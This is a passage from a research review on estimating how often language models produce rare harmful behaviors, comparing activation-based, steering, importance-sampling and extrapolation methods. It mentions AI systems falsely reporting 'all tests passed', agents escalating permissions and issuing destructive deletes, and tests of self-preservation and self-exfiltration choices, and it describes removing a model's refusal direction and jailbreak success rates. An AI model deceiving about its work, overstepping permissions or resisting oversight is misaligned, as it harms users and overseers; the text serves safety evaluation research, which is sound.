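The Alignment Research Center has since tried to build better activation methods on simpler networks. According to its *Competing with sampling*, the center's work in 2025 focused on outperforming random sampling. A conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle motivates this work. In Hilton's version, whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that reasons from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well, though it may need a hint about where the structure is.

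In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) confirmed a limited case, for multilayer perceptrons (plain feedforward networks) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. It tracks the means, the covariances and some higher-order terms that measure departures from a normal distribution.

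In one experiment, the method estimated how often a value inside a network 256 units wide would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples require, it kept its relative error below 30 percent for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000. It continued to beat the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 100 times lower. For probabilities below 1 in 5,695, random sampling with the same amount of computation was worse than always estimating zero.

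Trained networks are much harder, because training creates structure that the method doesn't account for. Wu and colleagues suggest that finding this structure will probably require access to the course of training, part of which a study of successive checkpoints would have. But the method also requires a mathematical description of the inputs, which ordinary prompts don't have. Even with random weights, it did worse than sampling in some tests on networks with eight hidden layers.

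### A different score and a different winner

Parulekar and Liu object to the adjustment that Wu and Hilton made before scoring. Choosing a, b and c requires knowing the true probabilities of similar events, which nobody would know in practice. The adjustment also hides failures, because a method that returned zero for every token would score the same as the best constant answer.

Parulekar and Liu propose a replacement, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. For a true probability Q and an estimate E, it is

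Q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − Q)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from Q to E.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes the loss for an error of a given ratio nearly the same for rare and very rare events. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes estimates that are too low relative to those that are too high. At α = 1.5, the loss is about 16 for an estimate that is 100 times too low or 100 times too high. At α = 2, it is about 94 for the low estimate and 3.6 for the high one. With ε at zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss again.

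Their new estimator, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), splits a rare event into more common steps, as described earlier for rollouts, but works on activations. Splitting needs a numerical score, which for a single target token is its logit minus the highest other logit. GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 activations, keeps the 40 percent with the highest scores and copies these until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes the score below the current cutoff, and repeats the process until the target token has the highest logit. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

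The random moves follow a distribution fitted to real activations, with heavier tails than a normal distribution. The fit still treats the whitened coordinates as independent, which is another form of the assumption behind QLD. GA-AMLS may also reach activations that no input can produce.

These are the average losses across the eight input sources, where lower is better:

| Penalty | Model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
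|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| | 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Heavier for low estimates (α = 2) | 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| | 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| | 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS performs best on all three models, clearly on two and narrowly on the third. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD performs best on all three because it usually overestimates. GA-AMLS is less biased overall but sometimes underestimates by a lot.

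The importance sampling methods, which did best under the earlier scoring, now do worst. They often found no hits for the rarest tokens, and no adjustment was made to these zero estimates. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved its results. The size of the gap depends partly on ε. With α = 1.5 and the ε they used, the penalty for a zero estimate is about 3,400 when the token's true probability is 10⁻⁵. Making ε 100 times larger would reduce the penalty to about 330.

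None of these raw estimates is accurate enough to rely on. Guessing one in ten million for every token, which requires knowing only the benchmark's range, would give an average loss of about 4.6 at α = 1.5. Guessing one in a million would give about 2.7 at α = 2. Both guesses beat every method in the table. The estimates do contain some information about which tokens are rarer, since the better methods beat a constant guess with Wu and Hilton's adjustment, but their absolute scale is unreliable.

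Repeating an estimate doesn't reveal its error. Parulekar and Liu ran QLD and GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets, and the estimates for a target were close together even when they were wrong by orders of magnitude. If a method's error for a given behavior were the same at every checkpoint, it would cancel out when checkpoints are compared. But training changes the distribution of activations, so the error may change too. Neither study tested whether it does.

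The worst GA-AMLS errors seem to come from the shape of the fitted tail. In a small test on hexadecimal inputs with 12 target tokens, fitting a normal distribution gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 92 percent of the tokens. That share fell to 8 percent with the heavier-tailed distribution used in the main experiments, and to zero with an even heavier-tailed one. A sample of ordinary activations contains few extreme cases, so it provides little information about which tail is right.

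GA-AMLS also takes a lot of computation. On the two-layer model it took 408 seconds per target, compared with 1.3 for QLD and 72 for ITGIS, and it did roughly 100 times as much arithmetic as ITGIS. If ITGIS used all 65,536 of its allowed model calls, naive sampling could run several million inputs with the same amount of arithmetic as GA-AMLS. That would be enough to measure the more common targets by counting, and the same inputs could be used for every target.

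### Choosing which error to risk

Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods, about 2 for overseeing products, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks. A developer screening an early checkpoint has good reason to prefer overestimates to underestimates, because further sampling can often expose an overestimate. If a method estimates a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the behavior appears in none of 10,000 independent responses, the estimate is almost certainly too high. An underestimate of one in a billion would probably end the investigation, and no practical sample would be large enough to correct it.

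The preference is weaker for a researcher who wants to know whether training created a tendency or strengthened an existing one. QLD can return a positive number for a combination that never occurs, and the researcher would then conclude that the tendency was already there. For that question, overestimating is more dangerous than underestimating, and an actual example of the behavior is more useful than an extrapolated rate.

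### From a token to a behavior

Single tokens are an unusually easy target. Developers worried about one specific token could block it, as the Alignment Research Center acknowledges. When a model samples at temperature 1 from a fixed prompt, one model call produces the logits that determine the probability of every possible next token, however small. For example, a token whose logit is 20 below the highest has a probability of at most about 1 in 500 million. Estimation becomes difficult when the probability is an average over many inputs, as in the benchmark, or when the behavior takes many tokens.

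Deception usually takes many tokens, and no logit corresponds to it. A coding model that writes "all tests passed" can be telling the truth in one rollout and lying in another, depending on what happened earlier, and the last-layer activations could be almost the same in both cases. QLD and GA-AMLS need a rule for which activations count as hits. The model's output layer provides that rule for the token "tree", but somebody has to supply it for deception.

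A researcher could use a judge model's answer as the target token. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of asking GPT-4 whether a piece of code contains bugs and counting how often its answer ends with "yes". In principle, applying QLD to the judge's activations on a few thousand responses would estimate how often the judge outputs "yes", including when it is wrong. QLD might also combine parts of two responses without the target behavior into an activation that no real response would produce. A probe, a small classifier that detects a behavior from a model's activations, could replace the judge, but it would also make errors.

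The Alignment Research Center's theoretical work assumes a detector that catches catastrophic actions and that a useful model almost never triggers. The center says it doesn't yet know how to build one. Even with a good detector, a practical method would have to account for everything between the prompt and the detector's output, including hundreds of sampled tokens and possibly the results of programs the model runs. Hilton agreed when a listener raised this point after his talk, and called the goal "scarily ambitious".

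## Tests on full responses from chat models

Chat models that almost always refuse harmful requests often have a small probability of answering them. Angell and colleagues found this in all five models they tested on the 313 requests described earlier:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
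| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could produce part of this effect. A judge that wrongly flagged one clean response in 10,000 would flag at least one response on 63 percent of the requests, even if the model never misbehaved. Olmo 3 had flagged responses on only 17.9 percent of the requests, so if false flags are equally likely on every request, the judge wrongly flags at most about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's responses. At that rate, false flags would affect about 18 percent of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B, far fewer than the 74 percent observed.

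Counting at this scale took over 3 million responses per model, which is too expensive to repeat at every checkpoint.

### Steering a model toward the behavior

Angell and colleagues replace most of the counting with importance sampling. Their proposal model is the target model made less safe by activation steering, which changes a network's activations, but not its weights, while it generates text.

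For harmful requests, they follow a recipe by Arditi and colleagues. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and record the activations just before the answer begins. At many layers and token positions, they subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. Each difference is a candidate "refusal direction". They then test the candidates on 64 other instructions and keep one whose removal makes the model comply with harmful requests but hardly changes its output on harmless ones. During generation, they subtract a fraction λ of each activation's component along that direction:

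new activation = h − λ(r·h)r

Here h is the original activation and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If the component along r is 8, setting λ to 0.75 reduces it to 2. A larger λ makes harmful responses more common but moves the proposal further from the target.

Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) need a different vector. The model answers questions under two sets of standing instructions, one that encourages the trait and one that only asks for helpful answers. A judge then picks out coherent responses with and without the trait. The steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups, and the researchers add it during generation. This method doesn't require the model to show the trait unprompted, but an early checkpoint that can't follow the instructions wouldn't provide the needed examples.

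To keep the weights of long responses from becoming too uneven, Angell and colleagues draw each token from a blend of the steered and target models' probabilities. They also use the remedy described earlier, in which the target model generates everything after the opening tokens. With an equal blend, a token's probability under the target is at most twice its probability under the blend. A response's weight is the product of these ratios, so a response of 100 tokens could still have a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Switching to the target after five tokens reduces the maximum to 2⁵, or 32.

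The researchers choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point with the cross-entropy method. They first generate responses under many random settings and keep the harmful ones. They weight each harmful response by how likely it is under the target compared with the models that generated it, so that the weighted collection approximates the target's own harmful responses. They then choose the candidate setting most likely to produce that collection. Evaluating a setting requires no new responses, only one pass through the network for each existing response.

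The best setting by this test also minimizes the divergence D in Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula, so it should need the fewest samples. But the choice depends only on the harmful responses found during the search, so it doesn't account for any way of producing a harmful response that none of the settings reached.

### What counting can confirm

Angell and colleagues tuned the settings on a tenth of the requests, then used them for all requests. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with the counts from 10,000 target responses. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 responses from the target would include no harmful response 95 percent of the time.

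Agreement with the counts is a weak test at the lowest rates, though. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 contains one harmful response on average, and a count of one is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests with a count of zero. If a request's true rate is 1 in 100,000, only about one reference sample in ten contains a harmful response, and those samples overstate the rate at least tenfold, so a correct estimate would look at least ten times too low.

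The researchers used 20 leading questions per trait to test for sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination. Ordinary questions would have been a harder test, but they elicit the traits so rarely that the researchers could not have obtained reference rates by counting.

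The estimates also depended heavily on how a request was worded. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, partly to forecast risk on unseen requests. Some paraphrases changed the estimated rate by several powers of ten. For one request, Phi-4's rate rose from about one in a million to 19 percent.

Naive sampling supported the high estimates. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 responses each, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful response to 11 percent of the original requests and 61 percent of the worst paraphrases. Sampling could not check the lowest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion. A researcher who follows a single wording through training may therefore see a large change that would not appear with a slightly different wording.

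### Training a proposal without examples

The cross-entropy method needs some harmful responses to learn from, and for very rare behaviors the search may not find any. Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, instead trains the proposal on a signal that changes before the behavior appears. They call this signal a surrogate. It is computed from the proposal's token probabilities and should rise as the behavior becomes more likely. The judge's verdict still defines the behavior.

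When the behavior is using a particular token anywhere in the response, the surrogate is that token's average log probability across all positions. If the token's probability rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at every position, the surrogate rises by 2.3, although the token still almost never appears. The surrogate's gradient therefore shows how to change the weights even when no sampled response contains the token.

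Training starts from the target model and takes 300 steps. At each step, the researchers sample 128 responses from the current proposal and adjust a small set of added weights to raise the surrogate. They subtract a penalty for divergence between the proposal's and the target's next-token probabilities at every position. The proposal concentrates on a few ways of producing the behavior if the penalty is too weak, and the behavior stays rare if the penalty is too strong.

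The method adjusts the penalty automatically based on the effective sample size of the batch. Once a tenth of the responses show the behavior, it uses only those responses. After training, the researchers freeze the proposal, draw new samples and weight them as in ordinary importance sampling.

The surrogate can be broader than the behavior. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate could reward the delete command alone. The proposal would then waste some samples on attempts without the permissions, which the judge would reject. A surrogate that is too narrow is worse, because it can leave some ways of producing the behavior with very little probability, and the penalty can't restore them.

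Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), using responses of 10 to 50 tokens. In 246 of the events, the model had to use a particular token, and in ten it had to use three tokens, in a set order or in any order. In the other 63, a simple classifier had to give the text more than a set probability of being profane. None of the events was a harmful answer to a chat request. The researchers chose these events because they could measure the true probabilities, which went down to about 10⁻⁹.

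For single tokens, they measured the true probability by adding up the token's probability at each position until it first appeared. Every ordinary response contributes to this estimate, even if it never contains the token. With about a million responses, the relative error was 0.74 percent for GPT-2's rarest 50-token event, which had a probability of 4 in a billion. By the same formula, about 600 responses would be enough for an error of 30 percent, without training a proposal. Single tokens are therefore a good test of Iterative Unalignment, but estimating their probabilities doesn't require it.

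The largest gains were on these single-token events. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, Iterative Unalignment used on average over 800 times less computation than naive sampling at every accuracy level reported, even counting the computation used for training. With 10-token responses, it needed about 350 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95 percent of the time, while naive sampling needed 87 million. That took about four minutes of computing time instead of nearly five days.

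With only 128 samples after training, the 95th percentile of the error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15, across 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. This is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a million, but an error this large could hide a tenfold change between two checkpoints.

For commoner events, training can cost more than it saves. These are the results for the five events that required three tokens in order, with the same accuracy target:

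| True probability | Reduction in samples | Reduction in total computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 12 times | none (59 times more) |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 113 times | none (2.4 times more) |
| 3.0 in 100,000 | 388 times | 1.4 times |
| 5.8 in 1,000,000 | 1,020 times | 7.6 times |
| 1.3 in 1,000,000 | 2,090 times | 35 times |

The method did less well when the three tokens could appear in any order, reducing the number of samples needed by at most a factor of 196. This was probably because the proposal had to cover more ways for the event to occur. Behaviors such as deception can occur in many more ways, and nobody has an equally direct surrogate for them. In a small test, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal for one token and used it on events that also accepted other tokens or required additional ones. The error grew in both cases.

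### Sampling only from the target

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Weighted Ensemble, that generates every token with the target model and so needs no proposal model. It gives more continuations to partial responses that look likely to end in the behavior. This is similar to splitting a rare event into steps, except that it doesn't discard every response that misses a step.

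Suppose we start 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and pause after a few tokens. Ten of them look promising and 990 don't. We redraw 500 copies from each group, dividing the group's total weight equally among its copies:

| Group | Responses before | Total weight | Copies after | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 10 | 0.01 | 500 | 0.00002 |
| Other | 990 | 0.99 | 500 | 0.00198 |

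If 50 of the promising copies end in the behavior and none of the others do, the estimate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.001. Naive sampling would have found about one case. In practice, the method pauses and regroups the responses many times before they finish.

The estimate is unbiased however the researcher groups the responses, as long as every occupied group keeps at least one copy. This is because the researcher redraws responses with probability proportional to their weight, so the expected total weight of each response's copies equals its original weight. A poor grouping can still make the estimate much noisier.

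This gives Weighted Ensemble some protection against missed routes. In the example, the unpromising group still has 500 copies, about half as many as under naive sampling. If most of the behavior comes from that group, the method will be somewhat less efficient than naive sampling, but it won't nearly eliminate the route, as a bad proposal can. Like splitting, however, the method can only copy what the target produces, so it doesn't help when a behavior depends on one very unlikely token.

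A perfect criterion for grouping responses is as hard to compute as a perfect score for splitting. One substitute is a judge's score for the unfinished text, but early in a response there may be little to score. Liu and colleagues therefore start by grouping responses with similar activations, which they expect to contain information about how the response will continue, and switch to the judge's score later.

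The first test estimated how often TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, would continue a prompt with toxic text. About a million ordinary responses gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each test run used 14,336 samples. With one of the better activation guides, the average estimate over 40 runs was 1.29 in 100,000. About 3 percent of those runs returned zero, whereas naive sampling with the same budget would be expected to return zero 84 percent of the time.

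The close agreement is partly luck, because the reference rests on only 13 hits and has a relative error of about 28 percent. The standard deviation across individual runs was 2 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself. Naive sampling would need only about twice as many samples to match the method's variance. It would need 0.38 times as many to match using the score alone and 0.18 times as many to match random grouping, so both were worse than naive sampling by this measure.

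On Llama 3.1 8B, the team estimated the rates of three kinds of harmful response, using 1,024 samples per run. The average estimates differed from the reference rates by 14 to 26 percent, compared with 31 to 129 percent for their version of Angell and colleagues' estimator. But in two of the three categories, that version produced harmful responses less often than Llama does, so it was probably badly tuned.

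The rates, between 0.25 and 3.8 percent, were also high enough for naive sampling to work.

With the same 1,024 samples, naive sampling would have a relative error of 16 to 19 percent for the two more common categories and 62 percent for the rarest. Weighted Ensemble's estimates varied between runs by about 20 percent for the first two and 27 percent for the rarest, so it improved on naive sampling only for the rarest category.

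Activation-guided estimation has another advantage when the definition of the behavior changes after sampling. In another TinyStories test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000, and reused the old samples. The activation-guided estimates stayed within about 2 percent of the new rate, while the two proposal-based methods were about 60 percent too low because their proposals had concentrated on the original, narrower behavior. Researchers who study checkpoints may well revise a judge after reading early responses, though naive samples would be equally reusable.

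Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also generate text only with the target model, but their method moves from one complete response to another. It cuts a response at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a score. Repeating this produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each response depends only on the one before. They run chains with ten strengths of preference for high scores and ten for low scores, then combine the samples with a statistical method that estimates and corrects for how much each preference distorted the distribution.

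The researchers tested this on TinyStories-8M, measuring how often the model would write text very hard to read. Using about 400 million generated tokens, the chains reached levels of difficulty that never appeared in 4.2 million ordinary responses, which used about as many tokens. In the extreme tail, doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by nearly their full value, so they trust only the order of magnitude there. Unexpectedly, many of the hardest texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave these repetitions a high probability. A proposal built from examples of difficult prose might have missed them.

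The chain needs a score that improves gradually as responses get closer to the behavior, and even a good score may not be enough. Yang and colleagues tested the method on five of their token events, using their surrogate as the score and 38 percent more computation than Iterative Unalignment. Its estimate was accurate for an event with a probability of 6 in 10,000 and about a third too low for one at 1 in 100,000. It found no hits for the other three events, which had probabilities of 2 in a million or less. Convergence checks can still pass in such cases. Iterative Unalignment was within a factor of 1.6 on all five events.

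### Repeating the estimate at every checkpoint

The methods differ in what they need from the researcher:

| Method | Access to the model | Examples of the behavior | Score or signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Activations and token probabilities | Contrasting prompts or responses, plus some hits for tuning | Judge's verdict only |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights and gradients | None | Surrogate computed from token probabilities |
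| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Continuing partial responses; activations for the best results | None | Score for partial responses |
| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | Continuing partial responses | None | Gradual score for complete responses |

A developer has full access to its own checkpoints, so computation and the choice of signal matter more than access. Steering with 1,000 samples for each of 313 requests would take about 6 million responses over 20 checkpoints, plus the work of finding and tuning a steering vector for each. Counting with 10,000 samples per request would take about 63 million responses.

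Iterative Unalignment needs 38,400 training responses for each event. On Gemma-2, training one proposal for 10-token responses took 45 minutes on one data-center GPU. Training proposals for ten behaviors at 20 checkpoints would therefore take about six days. On GPT-2, training time grew in proportion to response length. If the same holds for Gemma-2, training one proposal for 500-token responses would take about 38 hours. Weighted Ensemble requires no training, but it needs a new run for each checkpoint and prompt.

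With importance sampling, a researcher could sample 1,000 responses from one proposal, judge them once, and calculate their probabilities under all 20 checkpoints. Each checkpoint would then have its own weights and estimate, and would require only one pass through the network per response instead of a new round of sampling. Much of the sampling noise would also cancel when comparing neighboring checkpoints. The weights would become more uneven for checkpoints further from the model used to build the proposal, and long responses would make this worse.

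All four teams tested their methods on fixed models, so their results don't show whether an estimator's errors stay the same during training. Suppose a behavior's true rate remains at 1 in 10,000, but the proposal distribution covers ways of producing it that account for 90 percent of cases at one checkpoint and 30 percent at the next. The estimate would usually fall by two-thirds even though the true rate hadn't. Naive sampling could reveal the error at a late checkpoint where the behavior is common, but would take hundreds of thousands of responses at an early one.

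## Extrapolating from rates that can be measured

A researcher can measure a behavior where it is already common and extend the trend to where it is rare, instead of making the rare behavior common and then correcting for the change. Researchers have mainly extrapolated from a few hundred prompts to the worst of many thousands, and from a less safe model to the one being studied. Both methods need far fewer responses than counting does, but their estimates are accurate only if the trend continues past the last measured point.

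### From a few hundred prompts to the worst of many thousands

Jones and colleagues take p, each prompt's chance of producing the behavior, and convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so a forecast made on this scale can never exceed a probability of 1. They assume that among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of S, the share of prompts that score above ψ, falls along a straight line:

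log S = aψ + b

For the score that one prompt in n exceeds, S is 1/n. Substituting this gives −log n = aψ + b, and therefore

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print the formula with −b instead of +b, but the −b doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version above.

Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.6. The score then rises by 0.4 each time prompts become ten times rarer (a is about −5.76 and b about −16.1):

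| Rank of prompt | Score | Probability of the behavior | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.0006 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.6 | 0.007 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.2 | 0.04 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.8 | 0.11 | forecast |

With the printed sign, the last forecast would be 0.99.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. With 1,000 prompts, these scores range in rarity from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, so the fit covers a factor of 10 and the forecast extends it by another factor of 10 to 100. Even if the true tail is straight, ten scores determine its slope only to within about a third. In the example, an error of that size would change the last forecast to about 0.05 or 0.18.

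Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The largest of many random values tends to follow one of three distributions, and for one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of S is nearly straight in the tail. The argument for choosing the Gumbel is an analogy with training, where a language model's average loss falls as a power law as computation increases. Jones and colleagues suggest that trying more prompts is also a kind of optimization. Whether the tail is straight has to be checked for each model and behavior.

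### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests. The behavior they measured was writing one fixed sentence that contains the harmful information. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability of this behavior among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. However small the sentence's probability, they could compute it in a single pass through the network, so they didn't have to sample any responses.

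They compared the line with a log-normal fit, which models all the scores with a normal distribution and so depends mostly on ordinary prompts. These are the average errors, in powers of ten:

| Forecast | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, harmful information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, harmful information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
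| Worst system prompt, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above a threshold, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72 percent of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.0 to 1.3 powers of ten but barely improved the log-normal fit.

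The line underestimated the worst prompt 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. For a safety test, it is better to overestimate than to underestimate. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of the upward bias to how the method places the scores on the line. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the 1-in-1,001 score, but the highest score in a random sample is sometimes far more extreme than that. On average, this makes the forecast climb too fast.

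The tests of misaligned choices used multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (a model copying itself or important information elsewhere). Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them under up to 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions given to an assistant. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by an average of 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. These errors are small partly because the probabilities were often high. A developer would need a forecast when no system prompt in the evaluation set had pushed the probability of the misaligned answer above 50 percent, and on those questions the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The two methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues instead averaged over sets of ten questions.

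Most behaviors can't be measured by the probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and counted those containing a keyword that indicated the behavior. Using at most 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest rate among up to 10,000 prompts with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 when they used the highest rate already seen as the forecast. But 100 responses per prompt can't measure a rate much below 1 percent, and sampling even that many for 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 responses.

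Sampling noise also distorts the top scores. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have the same true rate of 1 percent. With 100 responses per prompt, the highest measured rate will usually be 5 or 6 percent, and the fitted line will extrapolate from noise alone. For faint tendencies, a researcher would need a better estimate of each prompt's rate before fitting the line.

### Prompts the sample doesn't contain

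Angell and colleagues obtain such estimates by importance sampling and use them to forecast risk on unseen queries without fitting a line. If a share F of the evaluated queries has a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a harm probability above τ is 1 − Fⁿ. They measured 30 percent of the 7,725 paraphrases described earlier and forecast the risk for the rest, and the forecasts were close to the observed risk.

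This method can't forecast anything worse than what the evaluation set contains. If none of about 2,300 evaluated queries exceeds τ, the formula gives a risk of zero for any number of new queries, although the data are compatible with a risk of up to about 73 percent for the next 1,000. The test was also fairly easy. Each request had 25 paraphrases, split at random between the two sets, so most of the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set.

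Fitting a line doesn't solve the harder problem of kinds of prompt that are missing from the sample. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a sample of 44 prompts will miss that kind 96 percent of the time, and the line will then describe only the ordinary prompts. A set of 10,000 prompts will contain about ten of the dangerous kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, forecasting how likely a model was to start its response with an offensive word. With 44 prompts, the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

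A larger sample doesn't guarantee a better forecast either. In another of their tests, on the smallest Qwen3 model, each forecast was for the worst score among ten times as many prompts as they had measured. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. They suspect that the scores level off near a maximum, so the extrapolated line keeps rising after the real scores have stopped.

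These extrapolations assume that future prompts come from the same source as the measured ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two prompt distributions can be almost identical by common overall measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, measuring only the mildest kind of attack and forecasting the others raised the squared error from 3.1 to 13.8.

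Their solution is to fine-tune the model until its tail is straight. On the toxic prompts, a version of this fine-tuning designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. This could help a developer who is about to release a model, but not a researcher who wants to know what an existing checkpoint does, because fine-tuning produces a different model.

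A related method extrapolates from a small number of attempts per request to a larger number. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, to the success rates of jailbreak attacks on different requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the percentage of requests on which an attacker would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends a Beta-based model and criticizes the common practice of fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. But a Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the model predicts that every attack will succeed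 given enough attempts, and it can't show whether some requests have a true rate of zero.

### From a less safe model to the original

Forecasts across prompts mostly describe how prompts differ. To estimate how often a model misbehaves on one given prompt, Pernice and Aranguri developed Logit Path Extrapolation, which they present in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026). They used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" variant, from which someone had removed the refusal direction. At each token, they run both models and mix their logits:

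mixed logits = α × original + (1 − α) × abliterated

Setting α = 0 gives the abliterated model, and α = 1 gives the original. Harmful answers become rarer as α rises, and Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly with α once the rate is well below 100 percent.

A simple case shows why. Suppose only two tokens can begin a response, one leading to refusal and one to compliance. The refusing token's logit is 8 points higher in the original model and 2 points lower in the abliterated one. In the mixture, its lead is 10α − 2:

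| α | Lead of the refusing token | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 11.9% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.7% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.67% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.034% |

Extending a line through the logarithms of the first two rates to α = 1 gives an estimate of 0.047 percent, not far from the true 0.034 percent. In a real response the models generate many tokens in sequence, so the logarithm of the rate may not follow a straight line.

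The procedure starts near the original model, at α = 0.95, and lowers α in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 rollouts at each step until at least half comply. It then moves back toward the original model, sampling up to 100 rollouts at each step, and stops at the first step where none comply. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the measured rates and uses that line to make the final estimate.

With 100 rollouts per step, the lowest rate that can enter the fit is 1 percent. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore means extending the line by three powers of ten, which magnifies small errors. For example, if the line is fitted to only two points, with 20 of 100 rollouts complying at α = 0.5 and 2 of 100 at α = 0.65, it gives about 1 in 11,000 for the original model. With one compliant rollout at α = 0.65 instead of two, it gives about 1 in 110,000. Fitting more points reduces this sensitivity.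 Stopping at the first step with no compliant rollouts also tends to make the final estimate too high, because a step with a true rate of 0.3 percent enters the fit only if it produces a compliant rollout, and then counts as at least 1 percent.

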